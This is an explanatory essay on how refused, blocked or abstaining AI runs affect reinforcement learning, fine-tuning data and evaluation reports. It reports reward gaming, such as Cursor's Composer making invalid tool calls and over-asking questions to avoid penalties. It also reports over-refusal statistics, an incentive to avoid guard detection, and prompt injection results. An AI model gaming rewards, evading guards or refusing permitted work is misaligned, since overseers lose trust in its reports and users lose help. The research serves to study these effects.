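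GRPO normally gives every token in a run the same advantage. Suppose an agent tries to delete a customer's records, a guard blocks the call, and the agent then completes its task another way. If the run counts as correct, training reinforces the attempted deletion along with everything else. To avoid this, the developer could leave the blocked call out of the update or subtract a penalty from the run's reward. Penalising blocked calls also rewards avoiding detection, because the penalty depends on whether the guard blocked the call, not on whether the call was harmful.

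### Runs that reach a limit

Reinforcement learning distinguishes termination, when a run reaches a natural end, from truncation, when something outside the task cuts it short. If a walking robot falls over, it can earn no more reward. If a time limit ends the run while the robot is still walking, it could have earned more, and a learner that treats the time limit like a fall will undervalue walking. A model refusal is closer to termination, because the agent chose to stop, and a safeguard block is closer to truncation.

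Language model developers have tried several ways of handling runs that exceed a length limit, and their results give some idea of the effect of dropping runs. *DAPO* (2025) argues that punishing every such run is unfair because the reasoning may have been sound. It tests masking, which leaves these runs out of the update, and proposes a gentler penalty that grows with length.

Masking has had opposite effects on different agents. In *ScienceIDE* (2026), which trains agents on scientific software, the average reward rose from 0.49 to 0.91 with masking, while without it the reward rose from 0.34 to 0.57 and then collapsed to 0.08. For the coding agent in *SWE-Master* (2026), masking led to a steady fall in reward and eventually to collapse, although an earlier coding agent, DeepSWE, had trained more stably with it. *SWE-Master* attributes the difference to harder training data and to its model's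 extensive earlier training on long tasks. That may be right, but the two cases differ in several ways.

In other work, penalizing overlong runs has worked better than masking them. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes a model that exceeded the length limit in about 40% of its early runs. Giving those runs negative advantages made its answers shorter without hurting later progress, while masking them made the answers shorten more slowly. *Cliff* also had to score overlong runs as wrong to keep training stable. Cursor saw no benefit from masking in small tests and decided against it.

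A more consistent finding is that masking weakens the pressure to stay within the limit. In *Breaking Training Bottlenecks* (2026), answers lengthened faster when the developers masked more of the overlong runs, and masking 30% of them had nearly the same effect as masking all. Training was most stable when they masked only overlong runs that also met other conditions, such as not repeating themselves. If a developer drops refused runs, training likewise loses its direct pressure against refusing. However, this is an inference from runs that were cut off for their length, whereas safeguards stop runs because of their content.

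Dropping runs can also leave too little data to learn from. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a training run in which many good attempts reached the length limit. Masking them removed most of the data and left too few runs per group to compare, so learning stalled without any error message. Raising the limit fixed the problem. Refusals could cause the same problem on a larger scale. On a set of tasks like the biology benchmark where Claude Fable 5.1 answered only 7 questions in 100, most groups of eight runs would have none left.

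### Learning from being interrupted

Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, examine what an agent learns when a person keeps stopping it. In their example, a warehouse robot earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. Half the time it rains, and someone has to shut the robot down outside and bring it in, so it earns 0. Going outside therefore earns an average of 0.5, and the robot learns to stay indoors, although its owners consider the outdoor work more important.

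If a safeguard wrongly blocks half of an agent's legitimate security tasks and each blocked run earns a reward of 0, the agent could learn to prefer less useful work that never triggers the safeguard, even if nobody intends this.

Excluding the interrupted runs would fix the robot's estimate in this example, because rain has nothing to do with how well the robot carries boxes. But Orseau and Armstrong warn that excluding such runs is also likely to introduce a bias. If the owner stopped the robot whenever it was about to drop a box, the remaining runs would make it look more careful than it is. Like that owner, safeguards are meant to intervene when something is about to go wrong.

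"Safely Interruptible Agents" proposes treating an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's behaviour instead of as part of the task. It proves that some learning methods then eventually act as if no further interruptions will come. Q-learning has this property because it values each step by the best action that could follow, whatever the agent was forced to do. Sarsa, a similar method, uses the action that actually followed, so interruptions affect its estimates unless the developer modifies it. The proof requires that the agent keep exploring every option and that interruptions sometimes fail to take effect, although the chance of such a failure can shrink towards zero.

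GRPO is closer to Sarsa in this respect, since it learns from the rewards its own runs received. A developer who uses it can't rely on the guarantee for Q-learning and has to consider the incentives created by the reward chosen for each blocked run.

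## What models learned from these rewards and filters

Cursor, which makes the code editor discussed earlier, trains its coding agent Composer partly on live use. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle of about five hours in which the company collects billions of tokens from users' sessions, turns the users' reactions into rewards, updates the model and tests it before release. Composer learned two unwanted habits this way, both because some of its behaviour escaped the penalty for failing.

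Composer needs tools to read files and run commands. At first, Cursor discarded every example with an invalid tool call. Composer then began making invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because a discarded example could never earn a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as negative examples.

In the earlier GRPO example, the model could likewise avoid a penalty by refusing, because refused runs were dropped from training. In Composer's case, penalties probably made ordinary attempts at hard tasks less likely, which left more probability for the steps that training never penalised.

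Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, so a reply that asked a question and changed no code could not lose points for a bad edit. Cursor does want questions when a request is ambiguous, but a quirk in the reward meant that nothing discouraged Composer from asking too often, and the share of replies with edits fell. Staff noticed the fall through monitoring and changed the reward. Cursor also tests Composer 2 for the opposite fault, "eager editing", with questions that the agent should answer without changing the code.

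This case is the closest public example of an agent learning from a rule about which runs to leave out of training, although neither habit was a safety refusal. The diagnosis is Cursor's own, and the company published no controlled comparison, such as a test of two copies of the model trained with and without the discarded examples. In Cursor's live test of Composer 1.5, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, but that figure reflects the whole training method, not the effect of either fix alone.

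### Losing "I don't know"

Shi, Zhao and Song ran controlled experiments on abstention in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (2025). They trained four small open models on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems, each with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model did not know the answer. But only a correct answer earned 1, and every other response, including "I don't know", earned 0. By the threshold rule, this reward never favours abstaining.

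The researchers then gave the models unanswerable questions, such as word problems missing a necessary fact. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct abstained on 30% of one set of word problems before training and 8% afterwards. Abstention fell for all four models on all three test sets, and 11 of the 12 final rates were below 10%.

In a second version of the experiment, the researchers replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones and gave a reward of 1 for answering "I don't know" to those. The table shows how often each model then abstained on the unanswerable word problems.

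| Model | Standard training | With 10% unanswerable problems |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% | 81% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% | 85% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | 79% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% | 4% |

The smallest model needed a larger share of unanswerable problems in its training data, and its abstention rate jumped to around 90% when that share was 30%. Accuracy mostly fell by 5 points or less, but the three Qwen models lost 7 to 10 points on a set of 40 competition questions. Some of that loss may come from faulty training data. Shi and colleagues had another model create the unanswerable problems, and about 13% of the sample they checked were not properly unanswerable. Problems that could still be solved would have taught the models to give up too soon.

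After training only on mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct abstained on 99% of a set of unanswerable factual questions. The researchers take this as a sign that it had learned to recognise the limits of its knowledge, but the result is hard to interpret. All the answerable questions in their tests were mathematical, so a model that said "I don't know" to every factual question would have scored 100%.

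*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested a wider range of questions from 20 datasets, including some that rest on false premises or depend on personal opinion. It compared two reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, with the ordinary models they were built from. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average when they should have abstained. This is weak evidence about rewards, though, because both reasoning models had learned to reason mainly by imitating worked examples.

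Better evidence comes from Tülu 3, a family of models whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. Abstention mostly improved during the first two stages, in which the model learned from example answers and then from preferences between answers. It fell after the last stage, which used reinforcement learning with rewards for answers that a program could check. On questions that lacked necessary context, however, abstention had already dropped sharply in the first stage. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the example answers included too few such questions. The small judge model they used to detect abstentions agreed with human labels 88% of the time, so minor differences between stages may reflect judging errors.

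### What a reward for abstaining changes

*TruthRL* has the most useful numbers on reward values because it trained the same model, Llama 3.1 8B, with four different rewards for abstaining. The reward was always 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. The test questions were factual, and the model could consult retrieved documents. The second column of the table applies the threshold rule to each reward. In the rows for −0.5 and +0.5, the percentage of correct answers is calculated as 100% minus the other two outcomes.

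| Reward for abstaining | Answering pays above | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| −1 | 0% | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

The model abstained more each time the reward rose, as the rule predicts. Raising the reward from −1 to 0 reduced correct answers by 3.7 points and wrong answers by 20.1 points, a tradeoff most users would probably accept. Raising it again to +0.5 was a much worse tradeoff, reducing correct answers by 6.1 points and wrong answers by 3.6 points.

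*TruthRL* concludes that a neutral reward of 0 for abstaining works best. That result depends partly on its scoring, which subtracts wrong answers from correct ones and, like the neutral reward, gives abstentions 0. If an abstention were worth more than about a quarter of a correct answer, as it might well be in a hospital, the model trained with a reward of +0.5 for abstaining would score higher.

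A neutral reward for refusing does not always work, however. *Knowing When to Quit* (Guan, Zeng et al., 2026) used the same rewards of 1, 0 and −1 to train two models on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The larger model, Qwen3-14B, increased its refusals from 7.9% to 24.6% of the test puzzles and also solved more of them. The smaller Qwen3-8B's refusals fell from 13.9% to 0.5%, and it got more than a third of the puzzles wrong. Raising the smaller model's refusal reward to 0.5 made almost no difference.

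Guan and colleagues argue that models trained to be helpful rarely refuse during practice, so they seldom receive the reward for refusing. That can't be the whole explanation, because before training the 8B model refused more of the test puzzles than the 14B model did. Their remedy still worked. For every failed attempt, they added a copy in which the model stopped before the final answer, admitted that it could not solve the puzzle and summarised its progress. The copy earned 0 and the original −1. After this training, the 8B model refused 37.2% of the puzzles and solved 61.0%, slightly more than before training, and gave almost no wrong answers.

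### From "I don't know" to "I won't"

These experiments measured abstention, so it is unclear how far their results apply to safety refusals. The incentives work the same way for both, but only if safety refusals come up in training. A set of mathematics problems contains no requests for malware, so training on it could reduce safety refusals only as a side effect.

Such a side effect is plausible, because Son and colleagues found that the two kinds of refusal share part of their internal mechanism. They also seem to fail at a similar point. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models register internally that a problem has no solution but answer it anyway. In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025), internal signs of a safety refusal stayed strong through most of the reasoning and dropped sharply just before the answer. Training on only the 1.3% of safety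 examples with the most severe drop cut the success rate of harmful requests to below 5%. The models evidently still had the ability to refuse, although neither study shows that rewards for correct answers had suppressed it.

It is reasonable to expect success-only rewards to weaken safety refusals too, but the percentages from the abstention experiments can't be used to estimate by how much. The remedies are less likely to carry over than the problem. Practice on unanswerable mathematics may teach a model to look for missing facts, but a request for malware can contain all the information the model needs. Confidence targets, as noted earlier, don't help with such requests either.

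### Training on successful runs

Developers also train agents by fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate a set of examples. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes the standard recipe for agents, in which developers generate several runs for each task and train only on the ones that solved it. They filter out failed runs because a model trained on them copies their mistakes.

The filter relies on the outcome label, so a mislabelled refusal becomes a training error. Consider again the invented agent that completed 60 of its 100 runs, failed 20 and refused 20, with 8 of the refusals right and 12 wrong. The training set depends on the rule for keeping a run:

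| Keep a run if | Completed | Failed | Right refusals | Wrong refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the task's tests pass | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| the status field reads "success" | 60 | 20 | 8 | 12 |
| a reviewer approves of what the agent did | 60 | 0 | 8 | 0 |

The first rule removes refusals from the data. The model gets no direct penalty for refusing, but every example it imitates shows the agent complying. The second rule can apply by accident, since Anthropic's Agent SDK usually gives refused runs the subtype "success". One in five examples is then a refusal, and most of those refusals are mistaken. If a classifier caused the refusal, the example may contain an empty reply or an unfinished sentence, which the model would learn to imitate.

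Some published filters would catch the status error. *Iris* (2026), which trains a search agent, keeps a run only if the software marks it as a success, a judge model finds the answer correct, and the agent used its tools for a minimum number of turns. *OffSeeker* (2026) checks for interface errors and wrong answers, among other things. A classifier block can pass an error check because it returns the normal code 200, but it would fail the answer check. Filters like these keep blocked runs out of the data, but they also remove correct refusals, because an agent that rightly declines on its first turn fails both the answer check and the minimum number of turns.

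No experiment described here trained a model on runs that a safeguard had blocked, but two of the abstention studies show that imitated refusals can spread to tasks outside the training data. Guan and colleagues fine-tuned models on correct Countdown solutions and valid refusals, a set that looks balanced. The models did well on Countdown, but on Sudoku, which the training had not covered, the 8B model refused 95% of the puzzles and solved none, although it had solved 47% before. *TruthRL* reports a similar effect in a model fine-tuned to say "I don't know" to factual questions beyond its knowledge. It abstained on 91% of a set of school mathematics problems, while the same model trained with the neutral reward abstained on 3%.

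Those models learned from refusals that were mostly correct. The status field would produce a training set in which most refusals are mistakes, and models trained on it would be unlikely to do better.

Developers have begun to use more than the outcome label to choose runs. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) has a model review each run in full and instructs it not to decide whether the run is worth imitating by success or failure alone. An agent that stops honestly at an obstacle it can't resolve may still be a good example. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* reports a manual check of 20 failed runs in which at most 24% of the steps were judged to be mistakes, so its method sorts individual steps instead of whole runs.

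*Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) measured what such a review adds for agents whose job was to train other models. Choosing runs by outcome alone gave a score of 26.13, choosing them by the agent's behavior gave 30.66, and using both filters gave a much higher score than either. The test did not involve refusals, but it shows that an outcome label can leave out information that matters for training.

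### Refusals after training on harmless tasks

Training data for agents usually consists of ordinary tasks done well, with nothing to refuse. Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025) studied how this affects safety in *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*. They fine-tuned models on harmless web-browsing or programming tasks and tested them before and after. The table gives the results for browsing.

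| Model | Harmless tasks completed | Harmful tasks completed | Harmful tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 2.4% → 22.4% | 23.8% → 61.9% | 31.7% → 7.9% |
| GLM-4-9B-Chat | 5.5% → 17.0% | 27.0% → 54.0% | 3.2% → 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 3.0% → 7.3% | 14.3% → 57.1% | 3.2% → 12.7% |

All three models completed far more harmful tasks after the training, but only Llama refused fewer. Qwen refused more often and still completed four times as many harmful tasks. GLM's increase in refusals was negligible. The percentages fit a test of 63 tasks, so the increase would be a single refusal. Fewer refusals therefore can't explain why Qwen and GLM completed more harmful tasks. The training made them better at completing tasks, including harmful ones.

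Llama's 38-point rise in harm came from both a drop in refusals and greater skill. If no refused task also counted as completed, Llama finished 35% of the harmful tasks it attempted before the training and 67% afterwards. The drop in refusals accounts for between 8 and 16 points of the rise, depending on which change one counts first, and greater skill accounts for the remainder.

Results were more uniform for programming, where refusals of harmful tasks fell in all five models tested, though by very different amounts. Gemini 2.0 Flash's refusal rate fell from 19.9% to 3.2%, while GPT-4o mini's fell only from 40.1% to 37.0%.

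Hahm and colleagues traced part of the change to the first few words of a reply. Before fine-tuning, every refusal by Llama in the browsing test began with "I cannot". Afterwards, the model gave much more probability to words that begin an action. When they forced each of the fine-tuned model's replies to start with "I can't", it refused every harmful browsing task, but its success on harmless ones fell from 22.4% to 10.3%. They then used an automated search to find better opening phrases. Compared with the fine-tuned agents alone, these phrases raised refusals of harmful tasks by an average of 68.3% in browsing and 44.6% in programming, and lowered performance on harmless tasks by 1.8%.

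Removing the harmful parts of a training set does not necessarily make it safe. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) used artificial agent runs, some from a model that the researchers had prompted to misbehave. After they filtered out the harmful actions, models trained on the rest still learned some of the misbehaviour. Scores on four general tests of safety and truthfulness fell by similar amounts in every model they trained, including those trained only on harmless data.

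An agent's setting can also lower its refusal rate, independently of training. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) gave models harmful tasks from AgentHarm and varied only the setting. The models refused most in plain conversation, less when tools were available, and least when they had to act through a tool. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) found the same weakness in models that work with images, and suggests that the original request becomes less prominent as tool results accumulate. Hahm and colleagues separated the effect of training from that of the setting by testing each model in the same setting both times. A developer who compares a chat model with the agent built from it would measure both effects at once.

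The obvious remedy is to include refusals in the training data, which requires deciding which ones were right. *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026) tested this on a small model by adding safety examples to ordinary tool-use data, with and without a filter that judged the quality of each run. The filtered examples improved safety more than the unfiltered ones and preserved more of the model's skill with tools.

### Rewarding safe help

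Safety training can also produce too many refusals. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI changed its training method for this reason. The company had been training models to either answer a request or refuse it, so small differences in wording could decide whether a model answered. Its o3 model fully answered a technical question about igniting pyrotechnic material from a distance but refused a blunter request for the same information.

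The newer method, which OpenAI used for GPT-5, scores the reply instead of the decision to refuse. One model rates its safety s from 0 to 1, another rates its helpfulness h from 0 to 1, and the reward is their product:

reward = h × s

Helpfulness includes indirect help, such as a clear reason for declining or a safer alternative. These invented scores for a borderline request show the effect.

| Reply | Safety | Helpfulness | Reward |
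|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer that seriously breaks the policy | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Bare refusal | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Refusal with useful alternatives | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| General answer without the dangerous details | 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Detailed answer that slightly breaks the policy | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 |

A bare refusal is safe but gets very little reward. On a harmless request it gets far less than a proper answer, so the reward discourages over-refusal without a separate rule. The bottom row shows a weakness of multiplying the two scores. A minor violation can increase the reward if it makes the reply helpful enough, unless the safety model marks the reply down heavily.

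OpenAI compared a model trained on safe completions with one trained to refuse; the two differed only in their safety training. Human reviewers judged both models' replies to 2,000 real ChatGPT prompts on topics related to illicit behaviour. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's replies as safe, against 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completion reply more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the other reply more helpful in 30%. On malicious requests, automated graders scored the safe-completion model more than one point higher on a four-point helpfulness scale. Part of that gain comes from the scale itself, which gives a bare refusal the lowest score. The graders also found the safe-completion model slightly less safe on malicious requests about illicit behaviour, though Yuan and colleagues say that the additional failures were probably less serious.

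This is good evidence for chat models, since the comparison was controlled and people who had not seen OpenAI's policy reached much the same verdict as the graders. It is harder to apply to agents, because a chatbot can describe in general terms how burglars choose a house, but a payment either goes through or it doesn't. When an agent can do a permitted part of the job, the run is hard to label as a success or a failure, because it was neither a refusal nor a completed task.

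*ALTSTEER* (2026) steers a model's internal activity so that it still declines but adds an explanation and constructive alternatives. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) rewards responses to harmless requests with the average of a helpfulness score and a score from a judge that looks for refusals. The judge's scale has five levels, from a direct answer to a reply that shuts the conversation down, so a hesitant but useful answer can score differently from a flat refusal.

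### Teaching agents when to refuse

Agarwal and colleagues report the most detailed results for agents. They gave their models a refusal tool and had a judge compare runs in pairs. They trained three small models on a benchmark of about 2,000 tasks, including harmful and harmless ones, then tested them on AgentHarm. The last column subtracts the refusal rate on harmless tasks from the rate on harmful ones, as *RefusalBench* did for biology prompts.

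| Model | Harmful tasks refused | Harmless tasks refused | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 94% → 88% | 43% → 19% | 51 → 69 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74% → 87% | 13% → 15% | 61 → 72 points |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 86% → 89% | 13% → 23% | 73 → 66 points |

Phi-4 was far too cautious before training, which removed more than half of its over-refusals. It also became somewhat less safe, refusing fewer harmful tasks and complying with 28% of direct prompt injections, up from 19%. Qwen2.5-7B improved the most clearly, and its average harm score halved. Qwen3-4B-Thinking became worse at telling harmful tasks from harmless ones, because its refusals of harmless tasks rose by 10 points and its refusals of harmful ones by only 3. On another benchmark, however, it completed 85% of harmless tasks, up from 44%, largely because it stopped getting stuck in endless reasoning.

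Agarwal and colleagues describe this pattern as training that corrects each model's main weakness. That description fits Phi-4 and Qwen2.5-7B well. Testing Qwen3-4B-Thinking only on harmful tasks would have shown a small improvement in safety and missed the larger rise in over-refusal.

The pairwise comparisons seem to have helped. Qwen2.5-7B refused 87% of harmful tasks when trained with them and 79% when the researchers trained it with a single score for each run. Direct prompt injections succeeded 42% of the time with pairwise comparisons and 51% with single scores. An explicit safety check before risky actions mattered more, since a version with the refusal tool but no check refused only 59% of harmful tasks.

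The researchers also gave the refusal tool and the safety check to GPT-4o without training it. Its refusal rate rose from 0% to 92% on harmful tasks and from 0% to 19% on harmless ones. The initial 0% on harmful tasks is hard to reconcile with the AgentHarm leaderboard, where GPT-4o refused 47.2% of harmful tasks. The researchers may have counted only calls to the refusal tool, which GPT-4o did not have in the first test. If so, some of the increase came from a change in what counted as a refusal. The harm score, which does not depend on detecting refusals, fell from 0.31 to 0.07 and is better evidence that GPT-4o's behaviour changed.

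## Recording and reporting refused runs separately

A single outcome label combines several judgments about a run, such as whether the agent did the job, whether anything went wrong and whether it was right to stop. A log can store these judgments separately, and anyone who needs a success rate or a reward can calculate it from them.

Suppose an agent is sorting a hospital laboratory's files. On its fifth turn it opens a file about a bacterium, and the provider's classifier blocks the next request. A fallback model takes over and finishes the job. A record of that run could look like this:

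| Question | Entry for this run | How to fill it in |
|---|---|---|
| What stopped or interrupted the run? | The provider's classifier | Automatic for most causes. A refusal in ordinary text needs a detector, plus a check of some transcripts by hand. |
| At which step? | Turn 6 of 14 | Automatic |
| What had the agent already done? | Moved 12 files, deleted none | Automatic for the list of actions. Deciding which ones matter takes judgement. |
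| Which model answered? | First model on turns 1 to 5, fallback on turns 6 to 14 | Automatic, if the harness saves the responding model's name on every turn |
| Was the task completed? | Yes | Automatic if a program can check the result, otherwise judgement |
| Did harm occur? | None found | Automatic for some harms, such as a payment to the wrong account, otherwise judgement |
| Was stopping the right response? | No, under version 3 of the policy | Judgement |

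No field should be inferred from another, because an agent can refuse after it has done damage, and a run can still succeed after an action is blocked. The harm field covers only harm that occurred, not harm that a blocked action might have caused.

Each judged field also needs the name of the reviewer or judge model and the policy version used. If the policy changes, reviewers can redo only that field without rerunning the agent.

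A missing answer needs its own value, since software may otherwise read a blank as "no". The software company DataRobot uses one in a safety test that scores refusals and other harmless replies as 1 and replies that comply with a harmful request as 0. If a content filter rejects the request to the judge model, the test marks the result "inconclusive" instead of 0, because the judge failed, not the agent.

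### What OpenTelemetry can record

Companies that use several providers would find such a record easier to keep if all their software used the same field names. OpenTelemetry, a widely used open standard for the data that programs produce as they run, has been developing such names for AI systems. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines fields for each call to a model, including the model requested, the model that responded, the reason it stopped and the type of any error. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* applies the same fields to a whole agent run.

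These fields cover part of the record well. In the records of individual calls, a fallback shows up as a difference between the requested and responding models. But the record of the whole run has space for only one responding model, so an analyst who reads only that record could miss the fallback.

The fields are less useful for finding out what stopped a run. *FinishReasonType*, in the documentation for the agent framework Koog, lists four standard reasons: the content was filtered, the reply reached its maximum length, the model called a tool, or the reply ended naturally. A refusal in ordinary text would normally be recorded as a natural ending, like every finished answer. The text would show the refusal, but OpenTelemetry makes storing messages optional and warns that they are likely to contain personal data. A developer who doesn't want to keep the text could run a refusal detector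 on it and store only the result.

Contributors have proposed a separate record for guardrails, which are safeguards outside the model. The draft, pull request 3233, would log one of five decisions for each guardrail check: allow, deny, modify, warn or audit. Judging by their names, "warn" and "audit" let the content through but leave a note.

"Modify" may be the most useful of the five for evaluators. When a safeguard quietly weakens an answer, as happened with Anthropic's hidden limits on Claude Fable 5, evaluators have no refusal to count. A "modify" entry would let them set those answers aside, but providers could still leave the field blank, even if they all used the same name for it.

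Microsoft's software already offers something close to the draft. In an example from its documentation, a guardrail called Azure Content Safety checks a model's input, finds hate speech, rates the risk as high with a score of 0.95, and records the decision "deny" with the reason "Blocked by policy". If a developer chains several guardrails, each can create its own record under the same operation. An analyst should therefore count affected runs rather than denials, since the number of denials could be much higher.

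OpenTelemetry does not seem to have adopted the proposal. Its conventions for agent runs list eight kinds of operation, none of them a guardrail check. Wang (2026) reports in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that the project moved all its AI conventions to a new repository in June 2026, and that this repository was still marked as under development on 21 August, with no official release. Wang's overview of the conventions at that time includes memory, tool calls and evaluation results, but no guardrail decisions. OpenTelemetry's *Moved* confirms that the project no longer maintains the AI conventions in the old repository. The proposal began there, so its supporters would presumably have to resubmit it.

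Even if the maintainers accepted a "deny" entry, it would record only what stopped an action. It would not cover model refusals, or show whether the agent finished the task anyway or whether the denial was right. Kovrr's *OpenTelemetry and AI Governance* (2026) argues that the conventions omit such verdicts on purpose, because a standard verdict would require a standard policy and organisations have different ones. The conventions do include a way to attach an evaluator's score, label and explanation to a reply, which could hold the judged fields.

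Field names have already changed several times in 2026. Kovrr advises keeping an internal record with its own field names and translating incoming data into it, so that a renamed field requires changing one line of the translation.

### How drug trials count interrupted treatment

Medical researchers have a similar problem when patients stop taking a drug partway through a trial or start taking another one. ICH E9(R1), a guideline from an international council of drug regulators and companies, calls these intercurrent events, meaning events after treatment begins that affect how researchers can interpret a measurement or whether it exists at all. Under the guideline, researchers should decide when planning the trial how each kind of event will count. The American regulator, the FDA, published the final text in May 2021 as nonbinding recommendations.

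Researchers can choose from five strategies. *A narrative review of estimands in drug development and regulatory evaluation* illustrates some of them with a trial of a pain treatment in which certain patients take extra painkillers. The table extends that example to all five and adds the nearest equivalent for a refused run.

| Strategy | Patients who take extra painkillers | Runs in which the agent refuses |
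|---|---|---|
| Treatment policy | Use their pain scores as measured | Grade whatever the user received, including a fallback model's answer |
| Composite | Give them the worst score | Count the refusal as a failure (or, in a safety test, as a success) |
| Hypothetical | Estimate their pain if no extra painkillers had been available | Estimate the result with the safeguard switched off |
| While on treatment | Use their scores up to the first extra painkiller | Grade the work done before the refusal |
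| Principal stratum | Study only patients who would not need extra painkillers on either treatment | Compare two models only on tasks that neither would refuse |

Evaluators of Claude Fable 5 used several of these strategies without naming them. The blended score follows the treatment policy strategy, and the score that counts refusals as zero follows the composite strategy. Anthropic followed the hypothetical strategy when it used Mythos 5, the same model without the classifiers.

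The hypothetical strategy needs particularly careful wording. The FDA text points out that "if the patient does not take additional medication" could mean that the medication was unavailable or that the patient didn't need it. "If the model had not refused" is just as vague. The evaluator might have switched off a classifier, retrained the model to refuse less, or reworded the task, and each could give a different score.

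Dropping refused runs from the denominator, which isn't one of the five strategies, most resembles a per-protocol analysis. That analysis usually keeps only the patients who completed their assigned treatment without major departures from the plan. *Different Clinical Questions Need Different Estimands* describes it as known to be biased. Patients who can tolerate one drug may differ from those who can tolerate another, so comparing the two groups mixes the effect of the drugs with differences between the patients.

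An AI evaluator can give the same task to both models, several times if necessary, and see which tasks each one refuses. In a clinical trial, each patient usually gets only one of the treatments, so researchers have to guess how that patient would have reacted to the other. Bellibatlu and colleagues came close to a principal stratum when they checked the 187 questions that all three of their judges answered, because every judge had been given the same questions.

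Some of the guideline's smaller rules also carry over well:

- Researchers can record the reason for an event as well as the event itself, so that stopping because of side effects counts differently from stopping because the drug didn't work. A classifier block and an exhausted budget deserve the same separation.
- The choice of strategy belongs to the type of event and not to the whole study, as *The estimands framework* explains. An evaluator could count model refusals as failures and rerun crashed runs in the same test.
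- A trial that uses the treatment policy strategy can also report how many patients took additional medication. A blended score needs the share of runs answered by the fallback model for the same reason.
- Reports should give the number and timing of each kind of event in each group, and say which analyses the researchers planned in advance.

### A minimal report

The invented agent introduced at the beginning completed 60 of its 100 runs, failed 20 and refused 20. Of the refusals, 8 were right and 12 were wrong. The 80 tasks it attempted were all benign, so it received 8 harmful tasks and 92 benign ones. Five lines are enough for a useful report. The second column of figures shows the results if all 20 refusals were classifier blocks and the operator then switched on fallback to a second model. That model declines the 8 harmful tasks, completes 9 of the other 12 and fails 3.

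| | No fallback | With fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed, out of all runs | 60 of 100 | 69 of 100 |
| Harmful tasks refused | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Benign tasks refused | 12 of 92 (13%) | 0 of 92 |
| Runs in which harm occurred | 0 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| Runs answered by the fallback model | 0 of 100 | 12 of 100 |

If all 20 refusals had been wrong, this report would list 20 refusals among 100 benign tasks and no harmful tasks, while the floor, the ceiling and the conditional rate would stay the same. Without the bottom line of the report, a reader might wrongly credit the first model with all 69 completed tasks.

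Counts matter as much as percentages because they show when a test has too few harmful tasks to support a strong claim about safety. For example, an agent that refuses only 69% of harmful tasks would still score "8 of 8" about one time in twenty.

Someone also has to label the tasks as harmful or benign before the runs. If reviewers look only at refused runs, they will miss the harmful tasks that the agent carried out. tairc recommends setting the expected response to each task in advance, with options between a full answer and a refusal, such as asking for clarification or helping with only part of the request. Its list of what a report should disclose is longer than the one above and includes the severity of each failure, the versions of the model and the policy, the test date, any exclusions and how often reviewers disagreed.

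### Objections to a longer report

A buyer comparing ten agents would have fifty lines to read, five per agent, and may want one number for each agent instead. A weighted average would provide that, but it can hide the failures that matter most. An agent that gives dangerous help in 10 of 5,000 tasks and handles the rest correctly would score 99.8%.

tairc suggests a pass condition with separate limits instead. A hospital might accept only agents that cause no severe harm in testing and refuse at most 5% of benign tasks, then rank those by tasks completed. The invented agent would fail this test without fallback and pass with it. The limits are still a matter of judgement, but the hospital has to state them openly, whereas a weighted average hides them in its weights. Where there is room for only one figure, such as a headline, the share of all runs completed is the best choice for most buyers,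 preferably with the refusal rate beside it: "60% completed, 20% refused".

Experts also disagree about which refusals are right, as the argument over dual-use biology prompts showed. This makes one field of the record uncertain but doesn't affect most of the others. Suppose two reviewers of the 20 refusals agree that 6 were right and 9 were wrong, but disagree about the other 5. The share of benign tasks refused is then between 10% (9 of 89) and 15% (14 of 94), depending on who is correct about those 5. The number of completed tasks stays at 60. tairc advises evaluators to keep such disagreements as evidence rather than force a verdict, and reporting a range does this. If reviewers disagree about most of the refusals, the range would be too wide to help choose an agent, but it would show that the organisation needs a clearer policy.

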